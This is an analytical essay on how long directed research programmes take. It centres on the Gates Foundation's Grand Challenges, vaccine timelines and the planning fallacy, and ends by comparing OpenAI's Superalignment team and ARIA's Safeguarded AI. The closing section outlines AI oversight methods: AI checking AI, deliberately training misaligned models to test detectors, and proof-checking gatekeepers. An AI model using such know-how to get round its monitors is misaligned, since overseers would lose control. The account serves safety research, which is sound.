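In 2008 Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues worked backward from treatments that had become famous between 1990 and 2004, meaning that at least one study claiming a benefit had collected 1,000 or more citations. They looked for the first paper or patent to describe each treatment. The median gap between that first description and fame was 24 years, and the middle half of the gaps ran from 14 to 44 years. Respectful Insolence's *the life cycle of translational research* (2008), a post on a medical researcher's blog, quotes their paper at length.

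That median includes treatments that later turned out to be useless or overrated, such as vitamin E, which had been around for decades before anyone claimed that it greatly improved survival. The median lag was 44 years for treatments that later research wholly or partly refuted and 17 years for the rest, so 17 years is the better guide for a funder who wants something that works. Even this count ends with a famous study and leaves out the time ordinary clinics took to offer the treatment.

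Seventeen years is also the figure that people in health policy usually quote for the time from research to practice. Morris and colleagues reviewed 23 papers to find where it came from, and found three sources that had each measured something different. One added up results from several studies of different stages, and a more careful sum gives between 17 and 23 years. Another traced papers on newborn care back through four generations of citations. The third gave 17 years as the upper limit for getting a drug from discovery to market.

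The agreement may be a coincidence, or it may come from the limits of the records. Citation indexes and memories only go back so far, so very long lags are hard to measure. Only one of the 23 papers measured the lag all the way to use in practice. A later study, *How long does biomedical research take?*, says that researchers have paid little attention to where in the process the time goes.

The figures in the table depend heavily on where each count starts and ends. The last row comes from a list of vaccines discussed below, and the others come from the review by Morris and colleagues.

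| What researchers measured | Count starts | Count ends | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| American drugs, 1980–1999 | First tests in people | Approval | 7.5 |
| Drugs in general | Discovery | On the market | 10 to 17 |
| Drugs with detailed histories, 1970–1995 | The science that made the drug possible | On the market | 28 on average (11 to 67) |
| Advances in newborn care | Research four citation generations back | Most recent paper | 13 to 21 |
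| Famous treatments, 1990–2004 | First description | Highly cited study | 24 (middle half 14 to 44) |
| Vaccines | Early research on the disease | Vaccine | 27 |

The first and third rows both describe drugs but differ by about twenty years because one count starts in the clinic and the other in the laboratory. Most of the foundation's teams started in the laboratory.

### Vaccines

More than half of the programme's money went to vaccine research, where the odds look quite good at first sight. *Estimating Probabilities of Success of Vaccine and Other Anti-Infective Therapeutic Development Programs* covers trials from January 2000 to January 2020, including those of 2,544 vaccine programmes. Industry's vaccine programmes had an estimated 39.6 percent chance of success, compared with 16.3 percent for its other drugs against infections.

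These odds are for candidates that have already reached human trials. They also vary widely between diseases, since industry's programmes had produced an approved vaccine in only 12 of the 27 disease categories. A company working on an improved flu vaccine knows from experience that a flu vaccine can be made. The foundation mostly wanted vaccines for diseases that had none, such as HIV, or whose existing vaccine worked poorly, such as tuberculosis.

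*Data-Driven Vaccine Clinical Trial Design Features and Associated Progress Patterns* reports that 35.8 percent of 1,618 vaccine trials from 2012 to 2022 led to a documented next stage of development. Africa had the lowest rate of any region, though the mix of diseases studied there may partly explain this.

Canada provides an even closer comparison, because its public health agency listed 30 priority germs for vaccine research in 2015. *Tracking Canada’s 2015 vaccine research and development priorities* reports progress on the list up to 2024. Of the 21 germs that had no approved vaccine in 2015, two had gained one, the respiratory virus RSV and dengue. Five germs had vaccines in the last phase of trials, but research on four others, including HIV, was at an earlier phase than in 2015.

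The longest estimates come from histories of individual vaccines. Rethink Priorities' *Analyzing the timeline of vaccine research* lists past development times with a median of 27 years and a mean of 31.8. Diphtheria took 40 years and meningitis 68. Much of the early work on these diseases used nineteenth-century tools, so the list probably overstates how long a vaccine takes now. It also includes guesses for vaccines that were unfinished at the time, and two of them were too late. It estimated that an Ebola vaccine would arrive in about 2022 and a malaria vaccine in about 2025, but regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and WHO first recommended a malaria vaccine in 2021.

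COVID-19 is the obvious objection to all these figures. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* asks how 17 years might shrink to 17 months, and notes that people can do extraordinary things in an extreme crisis. Governments bought doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked, and companies overlapped stages that normally follow one another. A $10 million grant can't create that urgency. Earlier research also helped. British regulators approved the Oxford vaccine in December 2020, seventeen years after Adrian Hill tested an early viral-vector vaccine against malaria in The Gambia.

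### The planning fallacy

If the evidence was so easy to find, it is odd that a board of eminent scientists and one of the world's most successful businessmen apparently did not use it. In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this mistake the *planning fallacy*, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take even when similar projects are known to have run late.

In 1994 Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross tested how well people predict when they will finish a task, using 37 psychology students who were completing their undergraduate theses. They asked each student for a realistic finishing date and for the date if everything went as badly as it possibly could. The realistic estimates averaged 34 days and the pessimistic ones 49. The students took 56 days on average, a week longer than even their pessimistic estimates, and only about 30 percent finished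 by their realistic date.

Kahneman and Tversky thought planners make this error because they usually take the *inside view*, imagining the steps of the particular project and adding up the time for each. Nobody can imagine all the ways a step might fail, so the total is too short. A planner who takes the *outside view* ignores most of the details and looks at how long similar projects took.

*Reference class* forecasting is a procedure for taking the outside view. The forecaster chooses a set of similar past projects, finds out how many were completed and how long they took, and starts from those figures. She then adjusts for what is special about the new project, but only as far as the evidence supports.

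Kahneman describes his own lapse in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). He was on a team writing a school course on decision-making, and the members, including Seymour Fox, an expert on school curricula, guessed that it would take about two years. A few minutes later, Kahneman asked Fox how long similar teams had needed. Fox said about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and needed eight years.

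The board's critical-path rule encouraged the inside view, which means judging a project by its own plan, because a clearly described path looks shorter than it is. The review panels could have asked how similar earlier attempts had gone, but the board's published criteria did not include this.

A case could be made for comparing the Grand Challenges projects with directed military research (nine years), treatments that held up (17 years) or vaccines (27 years). The choice of reference class would matter a great deal in deciding between 2015 and 2030 as a target. It matters much less in judging the 2010 target, because no sensible choice gives a figure as short as five years.

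### The War on Cancer

The War on Cancer, the best-known directed programme in medicine, had already missed its dates. In December 1969 a group of campaigners bought a full page in the New York Times to tell President Nixon that he could cure cancer. They suggested doing it by 1976, the country's 200th birthday, and compared the task to the moon landing. The programme followed the National Cancer Act, which Nixon signed in December 1971.

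The 1976 date passed without a cure. The age-adjusted US cancer death rate kept rising until 1991, twenty years into the programme, and has since fallen by about a third. Much of the fall is due to people giving up smoking, though earlier detection and better treatment also contributed. Even so, an assessment in 1991 would have greatly underestimated what the research would eventually contribute to treatment.

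Even so, in 2003, the year the Grand Challenges began, the director of the US National Cancer Institute set the optimistic goal of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015.

Varmus, who chaired the Grand Challenges board, knew this history from his own work. In 1976, the year in which the campaigners had hoped for a cure, he and Michael Bishop published the discovery that won them the Nobel Prize. They had found that the cancer-causing gene in a chicken virus came from a normal gene in healthy cells. Drugs aimed at the products of such genes reached patients in about 1998, more than twenty years later. Varmus still hoped to solve several challenges during the initiative.

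The board called cancer a "big problem" rather than a grand challenge because it has hundreds of causes and no single obstacle. Defining a grand challenge narrowly was a sensible way to avoid a goal as vague as "cure cancer". The definition made success easier to recognise, but it did not shorten the trials.

### A model of the 44 projects

A simple calculation shows what a twenty-year lag would mean for the whole portfolio. The assumptions are illustrative, and nobody at the foundation is known to have used them:

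- There are 44 projects, all starting in 2005.
- Each has a 20 percent chance of eventually producing something in use, the share that Gates hoped for in 2014. The projects succeed or fail independently.
- Among the projects that succeed, the median lag from grant to use is 20 years, slightly more than the 17 years for treatments that held up and less than the 27 for vaccines.
- The lags follow a *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the lag follows the familiar bell curve. This suits lags because they can't be negative and a few of them are very long. The standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.5, so about two-thirds of the successes arrive between year 12 and year 33.

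Let *N* be the number of projects, *p* the chance of eventual success, *m* the median lag and *s* the log standard deviation. The share of successes that have arrived by year *t* is

*F*(*t*) = Φ( ln(*t* / *m*) / *s* )

where ln is the natural logarithm and Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. The expected number of projects in use by year *t* is *N* × *p* × *F*(*t*), and the chance that none is in use yet is (1 − *p* × *F*(*t*)) raised to the power *N*.

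For year 10, ln(10/20) is −0.69, and dividing by 0.5 gives −1.39. About 8.3 percent of a bell curve lies below that point. The model gives 8.8 eventual successes (20 percent of 44), so about 0.7 would be expected by year 10. The chance of having none by then is (1 − 0.2 × 0.083) to the power 44, or 48 percent.

| Years after the grants | Expected in use, median lag 20 years | Chance of none | Expected in use, median lag 10 years | Chance of none |
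|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 98% | 0.7 | 48% |
| 10 | 0.7 | 48% | 4.4 | 1% |
| 15 | 2.5 | 8% | 7.0 | Under 0.1% |
| 20 | 4.4 | 1% | 8.1 | Under 0.1% |

Halving the median lag makes everything happen in half the time, so the two versions differ greatly at year 10. But Gates should have expected fewer than one success by year 5 under either version. The median lag would have to be about six years for him to expect three by then.

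Choosing projects with a better chance of success would hardly have helped meet the 2010 date. Even if all 44 projects were certain to succeed eventually, the expected number in use after five years would be only about 0.12 in the twenty-year version of the calculation.

The spread of the lags matters more, and it is wider than the model assumes. The middle half of the lags in the 2008 study ran from 14 to 44 years. A median of 24 years and a log standard deviation of 0.85 fit those figures fairly well, and give an expected 0.3 successes by year 5 and 1.3 by year 10. The wider spread produces a few more early successes, even though the typical project takes longer. The model's assumption that projects are independent is also too simple. The foundation dropped several heat-stable vaccine projects for much the same reason, and when projects tend to fail together, the chance of having no successes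 is higher than the model predicts.

### Failing, or judged too early?

In 2014, when the grants were a little over nine years old, HeraldNet reported that no project had yet made a significant contribution to saving lives. That result was certain if the portfolio was worthless, but it also had about an even chance of occurring if the portfolio would eventually produce nearly nine successes. Finding nothing in use at year 10 therefore only about doubles the odds that the programme was worthless. If the median lag were ten years, the same finding would multiply those odds by about a hundred.

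The critics of 2014 and the foundation's defenders were disagreeing about how long the lag was likely to be, though neither side put it that way. The programme had obviously failed by Gates's original timetable, but by the one the research literature supported, it was still too early to tell in 2014, and far too early in 2010.

That excuse gets weaker with time. By 2026, twenty-one years after the first grants, about 4.7 projects should be in use under the twenty-year version. On the strict count there is one, and the chance of one or none is about 4 percent. Including Murray's method makes two, and the chance of two or fewer is about 13 percent. So at least one of the assumptions is probably too optimistic. If only 5 percent of projects were ever going to succeed, the chance of one or none would be 67 percent. If the success rate is 20 percent but the median lag is 30 years, the chance is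 37 percent. The number of finished products doesn't yet show which of these is closer to the truth.

Delay also reduces the value of research that eventually succeeds. Morris and colleagues cite an estimate that British research on heart disease returned 13 percent a year in health gains if the benefits took 10 years to arrive, and 6 percent if they took 25.

Individual projects are easier to judge than the total, because research has found that technologies rarely reach human tests if they haven't done so within 10 to 12 years. By that standard, Stefan Kappe's malaria vaccine, which has reached a small trial in volunteers, is late but could still succeed. Abraham Sonenshein's vaccine spores had not reached human tests when his grant ended, and they probably never will.

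## Was the timetable the only mistake?

Critics attacked the programme before it had missed any deadline. Some thought poor countries would benefit more from better use of existing treatments than from new ones. Others doubted that a funder should name the problems in advance, or commit $10 million to each proposed solution. If the critics were right, the grants would have disappointed even with a realistic timetable.

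### Old tools and new ones

In March 2005, three months before the first grant offers, Anne-Emanuelle Birn of the University of Toronto criticised the programme in The Lancet. Her main complaint, quoted in Alliance magazine, was that the foundation had a "narrowly conceived understanding of health as the product of technical interventions".

Birn went through the fourteen challenges in turn. She agreed that a vaccine that needs no refrigerator would help a clinic without electricity, but electricity would also keep food fresh and let people study in the evening. She warned that a vaccine against diarrhoea might make clean water seem less urgent, and that putting every nutrient into a single crop would encourage people to depend on it, as the Irish had depended on potatoes before the famine of the 1840s. She also pointed out that infant mortality in Uruguay hardly changed for four decades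 while officials tried one health measure after another, and fell steeply only after the government introduced family allowances in 1943.

Uruguay is weak evidence, because antibiotics came into use in the same decade. Some of Birn's judgements of the individual challenges have held up better than others. She judged the two measurement challenges most favourably, and one of them led to Christopher Murray's interview method, which researchers still use. She called the insect challenges problematic, partly because mosquitoes had become resistant to the insecticide DDT, yet the dengue project came out of them. The enriched crops have stalled, though more because of difficult engineering and slow permits than dependence on one plant.

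Leroy, Habicht and colleagues (2007), in *Current priorities in health research funding and lack of impact*, sorted research grants on child mortality into those for better medical technology and those for getting technology to people and having them use it. Ninety-seven percent of the grants were for better technology. They estimated that the new technologies could cut child deaths by 22 percent, a third of the reduction possible from full use of existing ones. By that estimate, existing technologies could prevent about 66 percent of child deaths, and Birn had also written that existing measures could prevent two-thirds. The two figures may rest on the same earlier research, so their agreement is weak evidence.

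"Full use" is also a ceiling that no country reaches, and a grant for research on delivery would achieve only part of it. But new tools have to be delivered through the same clinics. Routine vaccines reach just over 70 percent of children in the African region, according to Exemplars in Global Health's *Grand Challenges*. If the 22 percent assumes that every child gets the new tools, 70 percent coverage would reduce it to about 15. To choose between the two kinds of research, a funder would need to know how many lives an extra million dollars saves in each, and the comparison by Leroy and colleagues doesn't show that.

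### Was the programme too small to matter?

The usual defence is that the programme was a small part of the foundation's work, and HeraldNet noted that it never took more than a small fraction of the budget. *The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation's grant-making programme for global health* (McCoy, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2009) provides the data needed to check this. It classifies all 1,094 global health grants, worth $8.95 billion, that the foundation awarded from 1998 to 2007.

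| Type of activity | $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development, and basic science | 3,269 | 36.5% |
| Health-care delivery | 2,156 | 24.1% |
| Supply and purchase of drugs, vaccines and equipment | 1,573 | 17.6% |
| Applied health research | 1,020 | 11.4% |
| Everything else, including advocacy and nutrition | 932 | 10.4% |

The $450 million for Grand Challenges in Global Health was about 5 percent of the total, or 14 percent of the money for research and development. Delivery and supply together received 42 percent of the total, more than research. In 2005, the year of the first Grand Challenges grants, the foundation also made a single grant of $750 million to the GAVI Alliance, which helps poor countries buy vaccines.

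David McCoy, the lead author, was one of the foundation's most persistent critics, but he and his colleagues also gave arguments against their own case. They noted that the foundation funded delivery too, that building health systems is the job of governments and other donors, and that it had a separate programme against hunger. They still wanted more data-based discussion of whether the foundation's approach worked. Cascade PBS (2009), a Seattle news outlet, objected that they had simply analysed a spreadsheet, and that articles in The Lancet accused the foundation of doing both too much research and too much service delivery.

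McCoy also complained that the foundation's heavy publicity for such projects distracted the world from health systems. The budget figures don't rule this out, because a programme with 5 percent of the money could have had much more than 5 percent of the headlines. The complaint is plausible but hard to test, because nobody knows what governments would have done without the publicity.

Recent events support the critics' view that delivery matters. The Gates Foundation's *With Child Deaths Projected to Rise for the First Time This Century* (2025) counts 4.6 million deaths of children under five in 2024 and projects a rise of just over 200,000. The foundation linked the projected rise to cuts in global health funding; vaccines and drugs had not become worse. It urged governments to spend their remaining money where it would save the most lives, which is close to what McCoy had been asking for.

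The critics were probably right that most avoidable deaths happened because existing tools didn't reach people, but that doesn't mean the foundation should have spent nothing on new ones. Their criticism is strongest against particular projects, such as the heat-stable vaccines, which were a mistake whatever share of the budget they took.

### Discoveries that nobody could have named

Even if technology was the right target, naming problems in advance would still favour the ones that scientists already understand. The board partly conceded this in 2003 when it excluded exploratory research.

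The history of the projects supports the objection. The life-shortening strain of *Wolbachia*, Adrian Hill's chimpanzee virus and the CRISPR tool behind the gene drive all came from work outside the programme. The 2003 board could not have asked for the CRISPR tool because it had not been invented yet.

That isn't necessarily a flaw. The NIH, the world's largest funder of biomedical research, still relies heavily on scientists who propose their own ideas. A few hundred million dollars for named problems is small beside the NIH's budget and hardly narrows the range of biomedical research, and a directed programme can reasonably use discoveries that others paid for.

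The defence is weaker for the diseases the foundation cared about most, because it was one of their main funders. In the late 1990s the world spent only about $84 million a year on malaria research, and McCoy and colleagues credit the foundation with helping to roughly treble that. They also cite an estimate that it provided about a fifth of all research money for neglected diseases. A former head of WHO's malaria programme complained that the foundation's dominance risked stifling the diversity of views among malaria scientists. When one funder is that important, the problems left off its list may get no money.

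### What it costs to move a scientist

Defenders of the programme say it drew able people into a neglected field. Gates said that few top scientists were working on global health when he launched it. In *Grand Challenges*, Peter Singer (2014), a bioethicist who shares his name with the philosopher, recalls that before 2003 people doubted whether world-class discovery science had a legitimate place in global health. He thinks the programme did more than anything else to settle the question. Singer helped to design the programme and later ran its Canadian counterpart, so he isn't a neutral witness.

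Research on other grants suggests that such moves are expensive. Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, studied competitions in which the NIH set aside about $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) compares scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH had named. Both effects faded after four to five years.

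Myers also looked at who applied. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that similarity to a scientist's earlier work mattered far more than the money on offer. The effect of being in the top percentile for similarity was about 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile. Myers estimated that scientists would need to expect about $4 million to change their research by 30 percent, a common degree of change in his data.

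The Grand Challenges grants averaged about $10 million, which was easily enough if only the size of a grant counts. But *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) measures money "in expectation", which also takes into account the chance of winning it. The programme offered $436.6 million to 43 of more than 1,500 teams, or about $290,000 per letter of intent. Even the 400 or so teams invited to write full proposals could expect only about $1 million each. If the $4 million is an expected sum, the grants were too uncertain to draw many scientists far from their existing work.

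Among the winners, Hill, O'Neill and Peter Beyer, one of the inventors of Golden Rice, all proposed to continue work they had begun years before. The gene drive team did gain a new recruit, the protein engineer David Baker, but not through the call for proposals.

Directed grants may still be worth the extra cost of getting scientists to change topics, because Myers found signs that they attract more productive scientists. His evidence also comes from much smaller competitions run by a government agency, and some scientists may have applied to Gates for the prestige or because they wanted to help.

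The fading effect is the bigger worry if recruitment is counted as a success. A five-year grant might hold a scientist's attention for only about as long as the money lasts. Rafi Ahmed's work moved towards cancer once companies offered to pay for it. Dominic Kwiatkowski's network lasted, but he was already a malaria researcher. HeraldNet based its verdict that recruitment had succeeded on a remark by Gates. Someone could check this by comparing what the winners and the best losing applicants were publishing ten years later, but there seems to be no such study.

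### Ten million dollars at a time

Buchsbaum had already blamed the large grants for making it hard to change course. Grand Challenges Canada similarly concluded that no single grant size suited every problem. It recommended that a funder start with about $100,000 for a proof of concept and pay more only when the project passes an agreed test, known as a stage gate.

This approach makes financial sense. If one idea in ten passes, a funder spends $1 million on first grants for each success. A second grant of $1 million brings the total to $2 million, a fifth of the average grant in 2005. Most of the failures cost only $100,000 each.

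Yet several of the best results came from teams, such as O'Neill's, that had enough money to change their approach. A $100,000 grant with a test at the end would probably have stopped Austin Burt's gene drive project at the fruit fly stage. Although large grants made the foundation less flexible, they gave scientists more flexibility, which advocates of small grants usually leave out.

Stage gates also take time. In the first round, almost eighteen months passed between the deadline for letters of intent and the first offers. If a funder took that long at each gate, a project with two gates would spend almost three years waiting.

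### Small grants, new questions and national copies

In 2008 the foundation launched Grand Challenges Explorations, a programme of $100,000 grants with a budget of $100 million over five years. Gates (2010), in *Great Ideas from Unexpected Places*, explained that many small grants could fund a first look at ideas that might otherwise go unexamined, and that people with little or no experience could apply. The foundation made 65 grants in 16 countries in the fifth round. The winners included a tuberculosis vaccine that people would eat in natto, a Japanese dish of fermented soya beans, and light-emitting blankets for babies with jaundice, according to Mungcal.

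That autumn the first nine winners received second grants of up to $1 million. One was Szabolcs Marka, a Columbia University astrophysicist who specialises in gravitational waves and wanted to use barriers of light to keep mosquitoes away from people. A grant of $100,000 was enough to interest him in malaria, which seems to contradict Myers, but he stayed in his field. Funding a side project by someone in a distant field can cost much less than persuading them to change careers.

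In *Grand Challenge Grants and the Gates Model*, a talk at a scientific meeting, Buchsbaum (2014) said that the foundation had made more than 800 of these grants in over 50 countries by February 2014. He said he would discuss the successes and failures so far. As with the large grants, nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of how many of the small Explorations projects succeeded.

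The relaunch in October 2014 changed the programme's subject matter. *Announcing the Next Phase of Grand Challenges* (Buchsbaum, 2014) described three new calls: for ways to help children thrive as well as survive, for ways to reach and empower the most vulnerable women and girls, and for new vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests for infectious diseases. HeraldNet found that many recent grants involved no new technology and that most had milestones built in. NCRP, which had complained that the programme ignored the social and political causes of disease, welcomed the call on women and girls in particular.

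HeraldNet reported in 2014 that the foundation had also begun sending more of the money to poorer countries, but gave no figure. Of the global health money the foundation gave from 1998 to 2007, excluding grants to international bodies, about 5 percent went to recipients in low- and middle-income countries and 82 percent to recipients in the United States. Only 12 of its 231 university grants went to poorer countries.

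Other funders copied the model, which Singer called the programme's one great surprise. Canada launched its version in 2010, Brazil in 2012 and India in 2013, and South Africa and Ethiopia followed by 2015, according to Tesfagiorgis. Each country sets its own priorities, so Grand Challenges Brazil, for example, pays Brazilian scientists to work on Brazilian problems. Senegal joined in 2022 and gave eight teams between $50,000 and $100,000 each, with at least two years of help developing their products and getting them to market. These national programmes are much closer to what Birn had wanted than anything in the original list, because people who know the local clinics choose the questions.

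### Faster, or only cheaper?

The best case for a quicker programme is Univercells, a Belgian company that makes equipment for vaccine factories. In 2015 it answered a call to cut the cost of a vaccine dose to 15 cents, when a typical dose cost between $1 and $10. Its co-founder, José Castillo, had a prototype made of aluminium and wood that investors thought too risky. Eight years after the award there were more than 250 Univercells systems around the world, according to Exemplars in Global Health, though its account is friendly and relies on Castillo for much of the story.

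Univercells is weak evidence about small grants. The funders committed $3 million a year for four years, and if that was for Univercells alone, its grant was about as large as the ones in 2005. Its product was also a machine for factories, so it didn't need the years of patient trials that a new vaccine does. It also helped that investors began calling once the award became public.

USAID's quick results had a similar explanation. Rajiv Shah, a former Gates Foundation official who ran the agency, said he had designed its version "to have impact quickly, at scale". Its best-known success, the antiseptic for newborn babies in Nepal, was already proven when the grant began. Such programmes save time by starting late in the process, after somebody else has paid for the earlier work. Buchsbaum worried about this kind of success, asking in the World Economic Forum's *How can we measure the impact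 of development programmes?* (2015), "Does lots of success mean you're tackling too many easy problems?"

Explorations instead started with the earliest ideas, so its projects had at least as far to go as the original ones. HeraldNet reported in 2014 that none had yet borne fruit. Under the model used earlier for the 44 projects, that would be likely even if some of the grants were going to succeed eventually. Suppose that 2 percent of 800 small grants, or 16, eventually lead to something in use, a tenth of the share that Gates hoped for among the large ones, and that the median lag is still 20 years. Even if all 800 had started in 2008, the expected number in use by 2014 would be about 0.13, and the chance of having none would be 88 percent.

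In the same model, small grants have one advantage in time. After ten years, 800 of them would have produced about 1.3 products in use, compared with 0.7 from the original 44. No single project moves any faster, but the first success tends to come sooner when there are more attempts. This result depends on the 2 percent figure, which is a guess. At 1 percent, the two programmes would be about equal.

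The redesign did less about adoption, the stage Gates had found so difficult. In 2013 several foundation-funded high-tech toilets were installed in the Indian city of Raichur, at about $8,000 each, and residents refused to use them. Doulaye Kone, who worked on the toilets at the foundation, said it was now looking beyond the technology and planning for mass production and for private companies to service the units. Those plans were sensible, but the foundation made them after the prototypes were built, as it had with the vaccines and the diagnostic device.

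On this evidence, the redesign mainly reduced the amount risked on each project. A few later projects reached users faster because they needed no clinical trials or began with something already proven.

### The programme since 2023

By October 2023 the Grand Challenges partners had committed $1.5 billion and were supporting about 4,000 teams in some 120 countries, according to Tesfagiorgis. That month several partners, including Senegal, called for projects that use AI to improve the health of vulnerable communities. In 2025 the US government closed USAID, which had run the American version of Grand Challenges, and Gates announced that the foundation would spend its remaining money and close at the end of 2045. A new vaccine begun in 2025 that took 27 years, the median in Rethink Priorities' list, would be ready seven years after the foundation closed.

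## What have directed AI safety programmes promised, and have they kept to their dates?

People who fund AI safety research often set dates by guessing when dangerous systems will arrive, whereas Gates expected heat-stable vaccines by 2010 because he thought scientists could make them by then. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a four-year deadline for learning how to control *superintelligence*, meaning AI much smarter than people, which the company believed could arrive this decade.

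A date of that kind is a deadline. It marks when the research has to be finished, however hard the work is, whereas a forecast gives the time when it will probably be finished. The two can be years apart, and funders seldom explain which they are giving.

Naming a goal also helps recruitment, as it did for the Gates Foundation. OpenAI told machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) that now was the time to switch.

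Three of the efforts described here set a target date: OpenAI's team, a British government programme called Safeguarded AI, and the AI company Anthropic, whose head set a target for his staff. All three allowed less than the five years given to the first Grand Challenges grants. A second British programme, the Alignment Project, set no date for its research.

### OpenAI's four years

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Its goal was to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". In an interview later that month, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike gave the target date as mid-2027.

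The company's argument began with a weakness in its own methods. Developers relied on people to judge whether a model's answers were good, and people can't reliably judge the work of a system much smarter than they are. The team therefore planned to build an AI researcher about as capable as a human one and give it vast computing power to work on the rest of the problem. First it had to make that researcher trustworthy, in three steps:

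1. Find a training method that still works on tasks people struggle to evaluate, partly by using AI systems to help check other AI systems.
2. Search the resulting model automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal workings.
3. Deliberately train some misaligned models, to see whether the checks catch them.

This would have done well with the Grand Challenges board. It names a specific roadblock, human supervision, and describes a path past it.

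OpenAI also defined success more carefully than the board had. It wrote in a footnote that solving the problem would include producing evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community. Having outsiders judge success is a good idea, but OpenAI didn't explain who belonged to this community or how many members had to agree. It set no interim dates and promised to share more of its roadmap later. It called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and admitted that it might fail, but gave no probability of failure.

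In July 2023, OpenAI promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date", a fixed amount that would become a smaller share of the total as the company added more. If OpenAI's computing power had doubled every year, the promised amount would have been 1.25 percent of the total by July 2027. It was still a large commitment by the standards of the field.

OpenAI apparently never gave the team the promised computing power. Fortune (2024) reported this from half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work, and Leike said publicly when he resigned in May 2024 that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough. Sutskever left the same week and OpenAI dissolved the team, ten months after announcing it and more than three years before its deadline.

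The team's sponsor seems not to have delivered the main thing it had promised, whereas the Gates Foundation was wrong about its timetable but did pay out its grants. The causes that delayed the Grand Challenges projects don't explain what happened to the team, which didn't run out of ideas and wasn't held up by a regulator.

A research team inside an AI company has a big advantage because the company can use the results on its own models without persuading a health ministry or anyone else. But the research competes with the company's products for chips, and the managers who would adopt the results can also stop funding the research.

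OpenAI still publishes alignment research and now helps fund other people's. But it doesn't appear to have renewed the promise for 2027, so it seems fair to say that OpenAI abandoned the programme before its deadline.

### Safeguarded AI: proofs instead of tests

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British government agency that pays for research too risky for most funders. Its Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million, according to the programme's home page, *Safeguarded AI*. The software engineer David Dalrymple designed the programme and was its first director.

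Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, began by criticising how developers check their models. They ask a model a finite set of questions, or hire skilled people to provoke it into unsafe behaviour. If these tests find no problem, the developers have learned very little, because users will try things that no tester thought of.

Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that covers every situation in a defined set. Call the set *I*, and let *C* be any one starting situation in it. The guarantee is that

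for every *C* in *I*, P(unsafe outcome, starting from *C*) ≤ *p*

where *p* is a limit that people have agreed to accept. He gave an example in which the limit is 1 in 10,000, and the unsafe outcome is that the AI harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

He called the system that would enforce such a guarantee a *gatekeeper*. It would work like this:

1. Human experts, with help from AI, build a mathematical model of the part of the world where a system will operate, such as a power grid. They also write down precisely what counts as harm.
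2. AI trains a controller for the grid and searches for a proof that the controller keeps the probability of harm below the limit.
3. A small program, simple enough for people to verify, checks the proof. The controller goes into use only if the proof passes.

The small program would reject a false proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. But a valid proof can still describe an unsafe system if the mathematical model leaves out something important about the grid, so Dalrymple wanted teams of humans to audit every model.

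By the end of the programme he hoped to have a proof of concept in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing clinical trials. This was a more modest promise than the Grand Challenges' "deliverable technologies", and more realistic for a short programme.

His larger aim was to persuade governments and companies to use the most powerful AI only under such guarantees until the world had built defences against rogue systems. In a simplified game-theoretic model, he worked out when rivals might accept this slower path. It would have to take less than 15 years and yield more than 5 percent of the value of unconstrained AI along the way. The 15 years is a condition for the plan to work, so if the path took 30 years, the agreement would probably collapse even if every proof was sound.

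#### Asking the users first

Dalrymple originally meant to approach potential users last. After feedback he decided to approach them second, after the theorists, so that their needs could shape the tools. ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million for a first phase with ten teams and planned a second phase of £8.4 million about a year later. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains to find out what they needed.

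The Gates Foundation, by contrast, was still asking whether a diagnostic machine would help patients when several teams already had prototypes. ARIA's approach doesn't guarantee that anyone will adopt its tools, but it reduces the risk of learning late that nobody will.

ARIA also scheduled a point at which work could stop. Innovate UK Business Connect's notice for applicants, *ARIA*, describes £14.2 million for software projects lasting 27 to 30 months, with a decision after the first 12 months on whether to continue.

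#### What changed, and why

The programme started in mid-2024. ARIA set aside £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, for the machine learning part, in which AI would learn to build the models and find the proofs. It intended to give all of this money to a single non-profit organisation with strong security, and it paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals.

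In late 2025, close to the deadline for those proposals, Dalrymple realised that he would probably choose none of them. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he said that over the past year "every frontier model has more capability than I expected". The abilities he had planned to pay for would probably arrive soon anyway, because the big AI companies were developing them. It hadn't occurred to him that he could cancel so late until ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?"

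ARIA then dropped the second phase for users, explaining that rapid progress had disproved its assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available. The gatekeeper made most sense if people could not use a powerful model without one.

By May 2026 Nora Ammann had taken over as director, with Dalrymple as an adviser. Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that the plan had also changed because a timely international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely. She moved the £18 million into the mathematical tools. The programme now aimed to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, by helping AI to write software with proofs of its correctness.

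The new goal starts from a later stage of research than the old one. An American military programme called HACMS showed that software backed by mathematical proofs could withstand determined hackers, even on a helicopter with people aboard. The obstacle was the labour of writing the proofs, which grows disproportionately as programs get larger, and AI might now do most of that work. USAID's antiseptic project in Nepal also started from a later stage of research.

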